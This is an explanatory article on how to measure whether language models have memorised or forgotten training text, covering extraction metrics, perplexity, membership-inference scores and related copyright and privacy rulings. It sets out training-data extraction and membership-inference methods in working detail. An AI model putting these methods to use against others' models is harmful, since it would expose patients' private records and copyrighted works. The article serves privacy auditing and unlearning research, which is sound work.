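# Measuring whether fine-tuned language models have forgotten, or never memorised, protected text

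## What does it mean to say that a fine-tuned model has memorised a text?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general writing. Many organisations then fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller collection of their own so that the model does a particular job better. That collection may be private or under copyright, and the fine-tuned model may be able to reproduce passages of it, sometimes word for word. The organisation then needs to know how much of the text the model has memorised and whether that text can be removed from the model.

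Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. One of the letters is about an invented patient, Marta Feld, whose patient number is 80417365. Knowing how a model produces text helps in understanding what it would mean for the model to have memorised her letter.

### Tokens, loss and decoding

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use "once upon a" as an example. After training on many fairy tales, a model might give "time" a probability of 0.95 and spread the remaining 0.05 over the other tokens, with a little for "midnight" if the training data include Poe's "The Raven".

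The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. It is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p shrinks. For a text of T tokens the losses add up:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

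Perplexity, a common summary score, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Training can lower the total loss on a letter by making the weights reflect either regularities that hold across thousands of letters or that letter in particular. Both can produce the same loss, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring memorisation.

Each of the clinic's training examples pairs the doctor's notes (the input) with the finished letter (the target). The model processes both, but developers commonly compute the loss only on the letter, so it matters where the patient number appears. If it appears only in the letter, each training step on that letter raises the probability the model assigns to the number's digits. If it appears only in the notes, no step directly trains the model to predict it, though the model may still learn to use it as a cue for the letter. If it appears in both,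 the model can lower its loss by copying the number from the notes, so memorising it helps less. A test that scores the notes and letter together does not distinguish between these cases.

A program needs a decoding rule to turn probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, appends it to the prompt and repeats, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws each next token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

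Greedy decoding and sampling can give very different impressions of whether the same model has memorised a passage. The chance that sampling produces the passage exactly is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, while sampling produces it about once in 200 attempts.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

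Loosely speaking, a model has "memorised" a text when it outputs that text. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, separate the state of the model from the events that reveal it. They define a model as having memorised a piece of training data when someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Regurgitation is the event in which the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user caused deliberately. Researchers who test models prompt them in order to cause regurgitation, so they nearly always report extraction.

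In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe the underlying property as an unusually high probability that the model gives to a specific sequence from the training data because of its training. This version is easier to measure. It also requires that training on the sequence caused the high probability, which is easy to overlook. High probability alone is not enough, since any decent model gives a high probability to "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter, whether or not it was trained on that letter.

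An output is evidence that a model has memorised a text only if it includes part of the text that the prompt did not supply. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with a trivial program that repeats whatever it receives, which can "generate" any text but has memorised none. They were answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by observing that a sufficiently precise way of measuring a toothpick would also yield the day's lead article, implying that the text comes from the prompt. Repeating Feld's number is therefore no evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains all of it. If the prompt gives only the first four digits, a correct last four is fairly good evidence, because a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 times.

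A model may have memorised a text even if it rarely produces it, for several reasons. The user may not supply the right prompt, and longer prompts from the original tend to elicit more memorised text. A company may place a filter between the model and its users. The decoding rule may also miss the text. Suppose that after "Marta Feld, patient number" the model gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5, and that after a correct start it gives each of the other seven digits 0.98 (taking one token per digit). Greedy decoding always picks the wrong first digit, so a clinic that tested only this way would report no problem, even though sampling would produce the full number in about 35% of attempts.

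Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model that doesn't always output a text it has memorised to a faulty jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise takes the coin and plays nothing. The record is still in the jukebox when it fails to play. Similarly, a user can set a model's temperature so high that it outputs gibberish, but this doesn't change the weights.

Memorisation also varies widely between texts. Lemley and Cooper describe their earlier experiments, in which a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, produced pages of plausible prose that did not match the book. Failing to extract a text is weaker evidence about memorisation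 than succeeding. Lemley and Cooper say only that the model "apparently" did not retain the novel, and they expect later methods to find text that current ones miss. They also cite studies in which further fine-tuning made a model reproduce books from its earlier training, so a text that seems absent now may reappear after more training.

### Two remedies, and what each should achieve

Developers can try to prevent memorisation or undo it afterwards. Prevention keeps a model from storing or outputting specific text, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data. Selective forgetting, usually called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it loses chosen text and keeps everything else.

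In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) trace unlearning to privacy rules and to work on smaller models, where researchers aimed for a result indistinguishable from retraining without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive. One substitute reverses the training step to raise the loss on the unwanted text, which Lizzo and Heck describe as unstable at scale and often harmful to unrelated abilities. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and use an additional model to steer the output away from the text. A developer can easily undo this, and presumably so can anyone who obtains the original weights.

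Tests of either remedy refer to three things:

- The **forget set** is the text that the model should lose, here every letter about Marta Feld.
- The **retain set** is what it should keep: the other patients' letters, and the general knowledge that makes the model useful.
- The **retain-only model** is a comparison model that the clinic makes by starting from the same base model and fine-tuning it in the same way, without the forget set.

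The retain-only model is the standard for comparison. It will still give a high probability to much of Feld's letter, because discharge letters share stock phrases, so a successful remedy should not push the probability of those phrases to zero. Making a retain-only model is often practical, since the clinic has to repeat only the fine-tuning. But the comparison isolates only the effect of fine-tuning. If a publisher fine-tunes a model on a novel that was already in the base model's training data, the retain-only model may reproduce the novel too. Two training runs on identical data with different random seeds also give different models, so a small gap between a treated model and a single retain-only model may be due to chance.

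Now suppose that Feld asks the clinic to remove her record. The request could mean at least three different things.

The narrowest aim is *no verbatim output*: the model should not continue her letter in its original words. This is the easiest to check, because a program can compare two strings. A model can pass such a check and still give her patient number in reply to a direct question, or state in fresh wording that she takes lithium. The *Sandman Slim* experiment shows how far the two can come apart. The output did not reproduce the novel, yet it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. (The model may have picked up the name from reviews or summaries.)

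A broader aim is *no recoverable fact*, meaning that no prompt, however worded, should bring out the number or the medication. This standard is clear for the number, since nobody could guess it. It is harder to apply to the medication, because any competent medical model may suggest lithium if the prompt mentions bipolar disorder, even one that never processed Feld's letter. A correct answer is evidence of memorisation only to the extent that the retain-only model does worse.

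The most demanding aim is *no trace that the record was used*. A model that reveals no facts from Feld's letter may still have a slightly lower loss on it than on comparable letters from elsewhere. A membership test, which uses a model's scores to predict whether a text was in its training data, could exploit that difference. If the clinic is psychiatric, this could expose the sensitive fact that she was a patient there. To meet this aim, the clinic needs a model that nobody can tell apart from a retain-only model.

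Meeting the last aim does not guarantee meeting the other two. If the retain set still contains a referral letter about one of Feld's relatives that also quotes Feld's patient number, the retain-only model may learn the number too. If it does, a forgetting method that matched this model perfectly would leave no trace of the deleted letters but would still leak the number. The fault would lie in the choice of forget set, and no comparison with the retain-only model would reveal it.

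### Why the law makes this practical

Privacy law is one reason to study whether models have memorised or forgotten text. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have personal data erased, and much of the research on forgetting cites it. Another reason is copyright, since Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts have begun to ask about the weights as well as the outputs. If a model contains a copy of a work in the legal sense, copying the model file also copies the work, even if nobody ever prompts the model for it. Unless a defence such as fair use applies, that copying is infringement, and a court could in principle order the model destroyed.

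The rulings so far conflict. In November 2025 a Munich court held that an OpenAI model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion, on different evidence. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a suit by GEMA, a German collecting society for musicians. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, says the judges treated memorisation in the model as a separate infringement and likened it to the lossy encoding of a JPEG or MP3 file.

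Scholars disagree along similar lines. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised, because American law defines a copy by what people can retrieve from it with a machine. Whether that copy infringes is a separate question. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reply that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They argue that extraction depends on the tester's prior knowledge and effort, and that an encrypted file is arguably not a copy either if nobody has the key. They want courts and auditors to examine outputs instead. Lemley and Cooper object that a prompt affects whether a text becomes visible, not whether training encoded it. They seem right on the technical point, since digits that were not in the prompt must have come from somewhere else. But this doesn't settle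 how much effort retrieval can take before "copy" is the wrong word.

They tentatively answer that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*. A model that produces a text once in a thousand attempts probably does not contain a copy of it, because the other 999 outputs are not stored in the weights, and it would be odd to say that the thousandth is. They concede that the memorised text may still be far more likely than any alternative. If it has a probability of one in a thousand and each alternative has one in a hundred million, a search for the most likely continuation may return it every time. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, and both scholars would prefer a rule based only on outputs, but their reading of current law goes partly against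 those companies. Their test also makes the legal answer depend on the state of extraction research. If someone finds a method that needs one prompt where earlier ones needed thousands, a model whose weights have not changed may contain a copy that it did not contain before.

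## How is it tested whether a model reproduces a text?

The clinic can test whether its model has memorised Marta Feld's letter by giving the model part of the letter and comparing its output with the rest. Several scores use this method, but they differ in how much text the tester supplies, the decoding rule and what counts as a match. These choices can reverse the conclusion about the same model.

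### Exact match after a prefix

In the most common version, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix) and lets it write 50 more by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 new tokens equal the true ones (the suffix). If z is the passage and g is the model's greedy continuation:

match(z) = 1 if g(z₁ … z₅₀) = z₅₁ … z₁₀₀, and 0 otherwise

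The extraction rate of a collection is the share of tested passages with a match of 1. If the rate is high, anyone who has the preceding words can get much of the collection out of the model at the first attempt. A low rate shows only that greedy decoding seldom reproduces 50 tokens in a row from such a prefix.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) still describes this prefix-and-match procedure as the typical protocol. The lengths of the prefix and the continuation are a convention. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that used 32 tokens for each and other work that tried prefixes of up to 500 tokens. Longer prefixes extract more on average, but not for every passage. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) tested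 individual passages with prefixes of 10 to 50 tokens and found that some were easiest to extract at an intermediate length.

The clinic's result depends heavily on where the text is cut. If Feld's patient number is in the prefix, the test gives the model the number it should be checking for. If the number is in the suffix, a single different word elsewhere in those 50 tokens makes the output fail the test, even when the model has written the number correctly. The clinic should also put the doctors' notes (without the number) before the prefix, because its model learned to write letters after notes and may behave differently without them.

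Hayes and colleagues tested a passage that is a real case like Feld's invented number, which greedy decoding missed because of a single wrong first digit. They used Pythia 12B, an open research model. For each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the model ranked the true token first. The true 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the text diverged from the original. Given the true text before it, every later token of the suffix ranked first. When each token was sampled from the 40 most likely (top-k sampling), the model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%. A user would need about six attempts on average to extract the passage, but the standard test records it as not extracted.

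### Extraction likelihood

An all-or-nothing match gives no credit for a nearly complete copy. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, an early study of how to make a language model forget specific passages, proposed a score that does. It also avoids committing to one prefix length. The tester cuts a text x of T tokens at one point after another, and each time lets the model continue from there. The score then depends on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

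OVERLAPₙ(a, b) = share of the n-grams in a that also occur in b

ELₙ(x) = [1 / (T − n)] × Σ OVERLAPₙ(f(x before t), x from t onwards), summed over t = 1, …, T − n

Here f is the model's continuation. Jang and colleagues set n to 10 and used greedy decoding. Despite its name, extraction likelihood is an average overlap, not a probability. It is 1 if, from every starting point, every ten-token run in the output also occurs in the true remainder, and 0 if no run from any starting point does.

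Suppose the model continues a passage with 50 tokens and gets only the 25th wrong. The output contains 41 runs of ten tokens, and ten of them include the error, so the overlap is 31/41, or 0.76. Exact match would give 0. Overlap is therefore a better measure for long passages, but it helps much less with short secrets. Feld's number has eight digits. If each digit is one token and the model puts the correct number into a sentence of its own, the score can be 0 even though the output contains the number. Shorter runs would catch the number, but they would also catch common phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact us".

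Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once its extraction likelihood and its token accuracy (the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly) had both fallen to the average for texts outside the training data. A baseline is necessary because unseen text also scores above zero, but an average over unrelated texts is a rough one. A discharge letter full of stock phrases may stay above it even if the model has memorised none of the letter, and an unusual letter may drop below it while the model still retains part of the content. Extraction likelihood is also slow to compute, requiring 190 separate continuations for each 200-token passage in their experiments.

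### ROUGE-L

Many tests of forgetting put a question to the model instead of a prefix, and a correct answer can then take many forms. The usual score for such answers is ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

R = LCS / number of words in the true answer

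P = LCS / number of words in the model's answer

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The constant β sets the balance between recall (R) and precision (P), and β = 1 weighs them equally. Some studies report only R. A score near 1 means the two answers have almost the same words in the same order, and a score near 0 means they have few in common.

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so a reply can score high without containing the fact that the clinic or an author wants removed. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on them and then try to make it forget some of the authors. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv, and the right name is Moshe Ben-David. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model's reply after unlearning with a method called NPO: "The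 full name of the author is Amos Golan." Suppose the reference answer is "The full name of the author is Moshe Ben-David". Each sentence has nine words and they share the first seven, so R and P are both 7/9 and ROUGE-L is 0.78, even though the name is wrong.

TOFU's actual reference makes the problem worse because it is a 13-word sentence that repeats the birthplace and birth date from the question before giving the name. The retain-only model, which never had the record, repeats the same details but gives the wrong name, Amos Golan. Its answer shares ten words with the reference and scores 0.69. Under a different sampling setting, the NPO model leaks the right name in the short sentence above, which shares only five words with the reference and scores 0.45. Anyone who ranked the two models by ROUGE-L would conclude that the one that leaks the name had forgotten more than the one that never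 learned it.

The same error appears in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), where 37.5% of correct answers scored below 20 out of 100. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for unlearning tests, warn of the opposite error, in which a model earns a high score from parts of an answer unrelated to the target fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) documents both errors and instead uses a second language model to judge whether the reply contains the requested information. This model's verdicts were closer to those of human evaluators.

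ROUGE-L works better when the reference contains little besides the protected fact. For questions about news articles, where the true answer may be just "100 gigabytes", Reisizadeh and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall, because a long reply can score well only by including those words. For TOFU's full-sentence answers, they switch to scores that compare meaning. A tester who uses ROUGE-L on full sentences needs the retain-only model's score for comparison, since a score of 0.5 may come entirely from the phrasing of the question.

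### Extraction strength

Extraction strength goes back to exact matching but varies how much help the model gets. In the version that Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend, the tester looks for the smallest number k such that the model, given the question and the first k tokens of the true answer y, completes all the rest exactly under greedy decoding. With |y| for the length of the answer:

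ES = 1 − k / |y|

The value is 1 if the model produces the complete answer from the question alone, and 0 if the tester has to supply the whole answer.

The completion is exact only if the model's top choice is right at every remaining position, so k is the position of the last token that the model gets wrong when given the true text before it. Extraction strength is therefore the share of the text after the last mistake. If the model's top choice is wrong exactly once in a 200-token letter, the score is 0.95 when the mistake is at token 10 but 0.05 when it is at token 190, although the model predicts the same number of tokens correctly in both cases.

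For the same reason, a letter that ends with 20 tokens of standard courtesies will score at least 0.1 on any model that has learned to write the clinic's letters, including the retain-only model. The score works well in the Tel Aviv example, where the name comes last. If the model predicts "Amos" but continues correctly once given "Moshe", extraction strength is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11 (treating each word as one token), while ROUGE-L is 0.78.

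Recent work often reports the two scores together. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model whose extraction strength averaged about 0.96 on the TOFU answers it was meant to forget. The paper's method trains the model to give a polite refusal while also lowering the probability of the original answer, and this brought extraction strength to zero. Training only on refusals produced replies that closely resembled the intended ones (ROUGE-L of 0.87), but the extraction strength of the original answers was still 0.83. On average, the model needed only about a sixth of the old answer to produce the rest, which a tester would have missed by looking only at the replies.

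A low extraction strength on the forget set can also come from a broken model, so it is a good result only if the model still answers other questions. Ju and colleagues tested two methods that work mainly by raising the loss on the forget set. Both reduced extraction strength to 0.03 or below, but ROUGE-L recall on the questions that the model should still answer also fell to almost zero.

### Sequence probability

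All the scores so far depend on what the model happens to write, usually under greedy decoding. A true token with a probability of 0.49 looks the same as one with 0.0001 if another token outranks it. Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model writes the whole suffix. For a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of m tokens:

p = p(z at a+1 | prefix) × p(z at a+2 | prefix, z at a+1) × … × p(z at a+m | everything before it)

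The tester can get every factor from a single pass of the model over the true passage, without generating any text. In practice, the tester adds the logarithms of the factors and takes the exponential of the sum. This requires access to the token probabilities, which the clinic has for its own model but an outsider may not have for a commercial one.

A value near 1 means that almost every attempt reproduces the suffix word for word, and a value near 0 means that almost none does. Values that look tiny can still matter, because p is a product of many factors and because users can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts with the same prompt produce at least one verbatim copy with probability

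1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance of at least q, the number of attempts must satisfy n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p). At p = 0.01 and q = 0.95 this gives 298.1, so a user needs 299 attempts. (One hundred attempts, the average wait for a first success, give a chance of only 63%.) For a suffix of 50 tokens:

| Sequence probability | Typical probability per token | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
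|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.912 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.871 | 693 | 2,995 |

Whether 299 attempts is a lot depends on the text being sought. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit. They point out that an attacker can check a credit card number by other means, and so can pick the right output from many wrong ones. Someone seeking a paragraph of a novel usually can't tell which of 299 versions is the real one.

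The main experiment used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection that was in Pythia's training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy exact match extracted 1.3% of the passages, while top-k sampling with no limit on attempts extracted 9.04%. More attempts can't raise that figure because top-k sampling never picks a token outside the 40 most likely, so a passage with even one such token has a probability of exactly zero. The greedy test can also overestimate extraction. If a passage counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate, so a service that allows each user only a handful of attempts would leak less than the greedy rate suggests.

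The choice of test changed which model looked safer. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce text that wasn't in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 unseen emails from a different collection. With 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. So chance matches occur with very many attempts, but they can't explain most of the extraction.

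Sequence probability has two limits. First, it falls with length, so only suffixes of the same length can be compared fairly. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix has one of about 0.003%. Second, it covers only the exact wording, so it leaves out the probability of near-identical versions, such as those with a changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) aims to fill this gap.

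### Two hundred books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far to use sequence probability. It reports the *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* results that Lemley and Cooper later discussed for lawyers. The researchers measured how well 14 open-weight models had memorised each of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They drew half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

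For each book they slid a 100-token window through the text in steps of ten characters, which gives roughly 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. In every window they computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50, under top-k sampling. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. The score for the whole book is its coverage:

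coverage(τ) = share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with p ≥ τ

Coverage near 100% means that the model can reproduce practically every part of the book when it has the preceding 50 tokens. Coverage near zero means that it can do so almost nowhere. These are the figures for two books that were in the training data of all three models listed:

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
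|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

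Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were large exceptions that an average would not show. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but essentially all of Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Popularity seems to be part of the explanation. *Memorization* (2025), a separate study of books, found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, and popular books probably occur in the training data in many copies and quotations.

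Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage on Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with the standard 50-token prefix and nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. Running only the standard test would therefore badly underestimate how much of such a text the model has memorised. However, some passages from other books could not be extracted at any prefix length tested.

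Cooper and colleagues also tested their procedure on books that the models should not have memorised. In four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, it found only copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, all the remaining suffixes had probabilities less than a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only a few short passages, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably memorised these from other sources. Extracting a passage therefore shows that the model has memorised the words, but not that it learned them from the book being tested.

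Measuring coverage requires a copy of the book, because the tester supplies the true text before every suffix. High coverage therefore does not show that a reader without a copy could obtain the book this way. To produce their whole-book copy of *Harry Potter*, the researchers instead prompted Llama 3.1 70B with just "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a decoding method that tracks several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable one at the end. After that prompt, the model continued from its own output, apart from chapter headings that the program inserted. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the real book, where 1 is a perfect match.

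All 14 models in the study are pretrained rather than fine-tuned, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of how much a model retains from a few passes over a few thousand discharge letters. The clinic could use the same procedure, but it would need a different threshold. A probability of 0.1% is strong evidence that a model has memorised a page of a novel, because no model would otherwise predict the page word for word. Stock paragraphs in the clinic's letters would reach that probability even on the retain-only model. The clinic would therefore have to run the same windows through both models and look for passages where the fine-tuned one gives a much higher probability.

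## What do perplexity and token accuracy show, and what do they miss?

Most extraction tests require the model to generate text, which is slow, and the strictest give only a yes-or-no result for each passage. Researchers who study forgetting therefore often use scores that don't require generation. They feed the model the true text and record the probability it assigns to each next token. They supply the true token even where the model's top choice is wrong, which is called teacher forcing. Sequence probability comes from the same kind of pass, but perplexity and token accuracy average over the whole text, which causes most of their weaknesses.

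### How the scores work

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the true next token. Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a loss of 1 nat means that the model gave the true token a probability of about 0.37. Perplexity has no upper limit, and its minimum is 1, which means that the model gave every true token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 20 means that the average loss was the same as if the model had spread its probability equally over 20 tokens, including the true one, at each position.

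Some studies report 1 divided by the perplexity instead. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) calls this score "probability" and defines it as exp(−average loss). It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the text is easy for the model to predict.

Token accuracy is also called memorization accuracy (by Jang and colleagues) and exact memorization (by Wang and colleagues). The second name is misleading because a text can score 90% even if the model never reproduces it exactly. Models also score above zero on text they haven't seen, since any decent model correctly guesses many of the next words in ordinary prose. Jang and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on 10,000 passages they had not been trained on, and the smallest model scored 30% and the largest 34%. The largest model scored 93.4% on passages known to be fairly easy to extract.

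Forgetting can also push token accuracy too low. In one run, the largest model had to forget a single passage, and its token accuracy on that passage ended at 3.0%. No ordinary text scores that low, so anyone who ran the passage through the model could tell that somebody had tried to remove it.

Perplexity and token accuracy are popular mainly because they are quick to compute. One pass through the model gives its predictions for every position. Extraction likelihood is so much slower that *UNDIAL* (2024), which proposes a method for making models forget, scores only every 40th position. For a 200-token passage, that means generating four continuations instead of 190.

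These metrics also change gradually. If training makes a passage slightly easier to predict, the loss falls slightly, whereas exact match stays at 0 until the model gets every token right. Developers can also optimise the loss directly, but it then becomes a poor measure of the result. For example, a forgetting method that raises the loss on the forget set will do well on perplexity almost by construction.

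### Perplexity on three kinds of text

A perplexity score is hard to interpret unless the tester says which text it was measured on. Perplexity on the **forget set** should rise after treatment. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the more firmly a model has memorised a text, the lower its perplexity on that text usually is. The target is the retain-only model's perplexity. If Marta Feld's letter has a perplexity of 1.3 before treatment and 6 on the retain-only model, a value of 4,000 afterwards is a sign that the treatment damaged the model or left an obvious trace.

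Perplexity can also rise while greedy decoding still reproduces the text. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that a method can score well on perplexity by lowering the probability of an answer, even if the greedy output doesn't change. Suppose a method lowers the probability of every token in a 50-token passage from 0.99 to 0.6. Perplexity rises from 1.01 to 1.67, and the chance of sampling the passage falls from 61% to less than one in a hundred billion. But a token with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, so greedy decoding still produces the whole passage. Token accuracy would reveal this because it stays at 1.

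On the **retain set**, or on general text, perplexity should stay where it was. Jang and colleagues found that it rose after forgetting, although average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks hardly changed for the larger models. They suggest that their method flattens the model's probabilities while mostly leaving its top choices alone, and they left perplexity out of their main results. I would not dismiss it so quickly

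For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average fell only from 49.8 to 49.7, but the score on the dialogue tests, which require the model to write, fell from 11.5 to 8.5.

High perplexity on held-out text can also accompany heavy memorisation. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that have both high accuracy and high perplexity. Each training step raises the probability of the token in the training example and lowers that of every alternative, including equally good ones. After many passes over a clinic's letters, a model might give "was discharged" nearly all the probability and "went home" almost none. It would still write good letters, but its perplexity would be high on any letter that used "went home".

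Perplexity on the **model's own answers** is a check of fluency. A second model usually scores the answers, and broken text tends to get a high value. A low value shows only that the text is easy to predict, which is also true of a reply that keeps repeating one phrase. *Less is More* (2026) instead uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply is gibberish. Neither check can show that the model has forgotten anything, since a reply that leaks Feld's number may be fluent.

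### Membership scores built on loss

Membership tests can start from the same token probabilities. These are the usual scores:

| Score | Calculation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LOSS | Average loss of the text | Training lowers the loss on the training texts |
| zlib | Loss divided by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common file compressor | Repetitive text has a low loss anyway, and it also compresses well |
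| Min-K | Average log-probability of the k% of tokens that the model found least likely | Unseen text usually contains a few surprising tokens |
| Min-K++ | As Min-K, after standardising each token's log-probability | A token may be unlikely only because many others were possible |

The tester standardises a token's log-probability by subtracting the mean log-probability at that position and dividing by the standard deviation. Both are calculated over all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

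Testers usually summarise a membership score as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more like training data than a randomly chosen outside text does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. After forgetting, an AUC well below 0.5 is also a failure, because an attacker can reverse the guess. This could happen if the deleted letters are harder for a treated model to predict than letters it was never trained on. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fine-tuned models memorise private details, therefore reports 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which gives 0.6 for an AUC of either 0.2 or 0.8.

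These scores help assess whether the model retains any trace of the record. Leaving no trace is the most demanding of the clinic's three possible aims. The scores don't measure whether anyone can extract the text, and the loss may be low only because the text is predictable.

### What an average can hide

Take a suffix of ten tokens in which the model's top choice is wrong only at the fourth. Token accuracy is 0.9. Exact match is 0, because greedy decoding writes the wrong fourth token. Extraction strength is 0.6: the tester must supply four tokens, after which the model completes the other six, so the score is 1 − 4/10. (The convention matters here. If k is the position at which the correct continuation starts, rather than the number of tokens supplied, it is 5 and the score is 0.5.)

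Token accuracy also ignores where the mistakes are. If a model makes 20 mistakes in a 200-token letter, token accuracy is 0.9 whether they all come in the last 20 tokens or one comes at every tenth token. In the first case the model can copy 180 tokens in a row, while in the second it never copies more than nine in a row.

Perplexity has a similar problem. Compare two suffixes of 50 tokens. The model gives every token of the first a probability of 0.911. In the second, it gives the tenth token a probability of 0.01 and all the others 0.999.

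| | Even suffix | Suffix with one unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| Sequence probability | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Token accuracy | 1 | 0.98 |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| Extraction strength | 1 | 0.8 |
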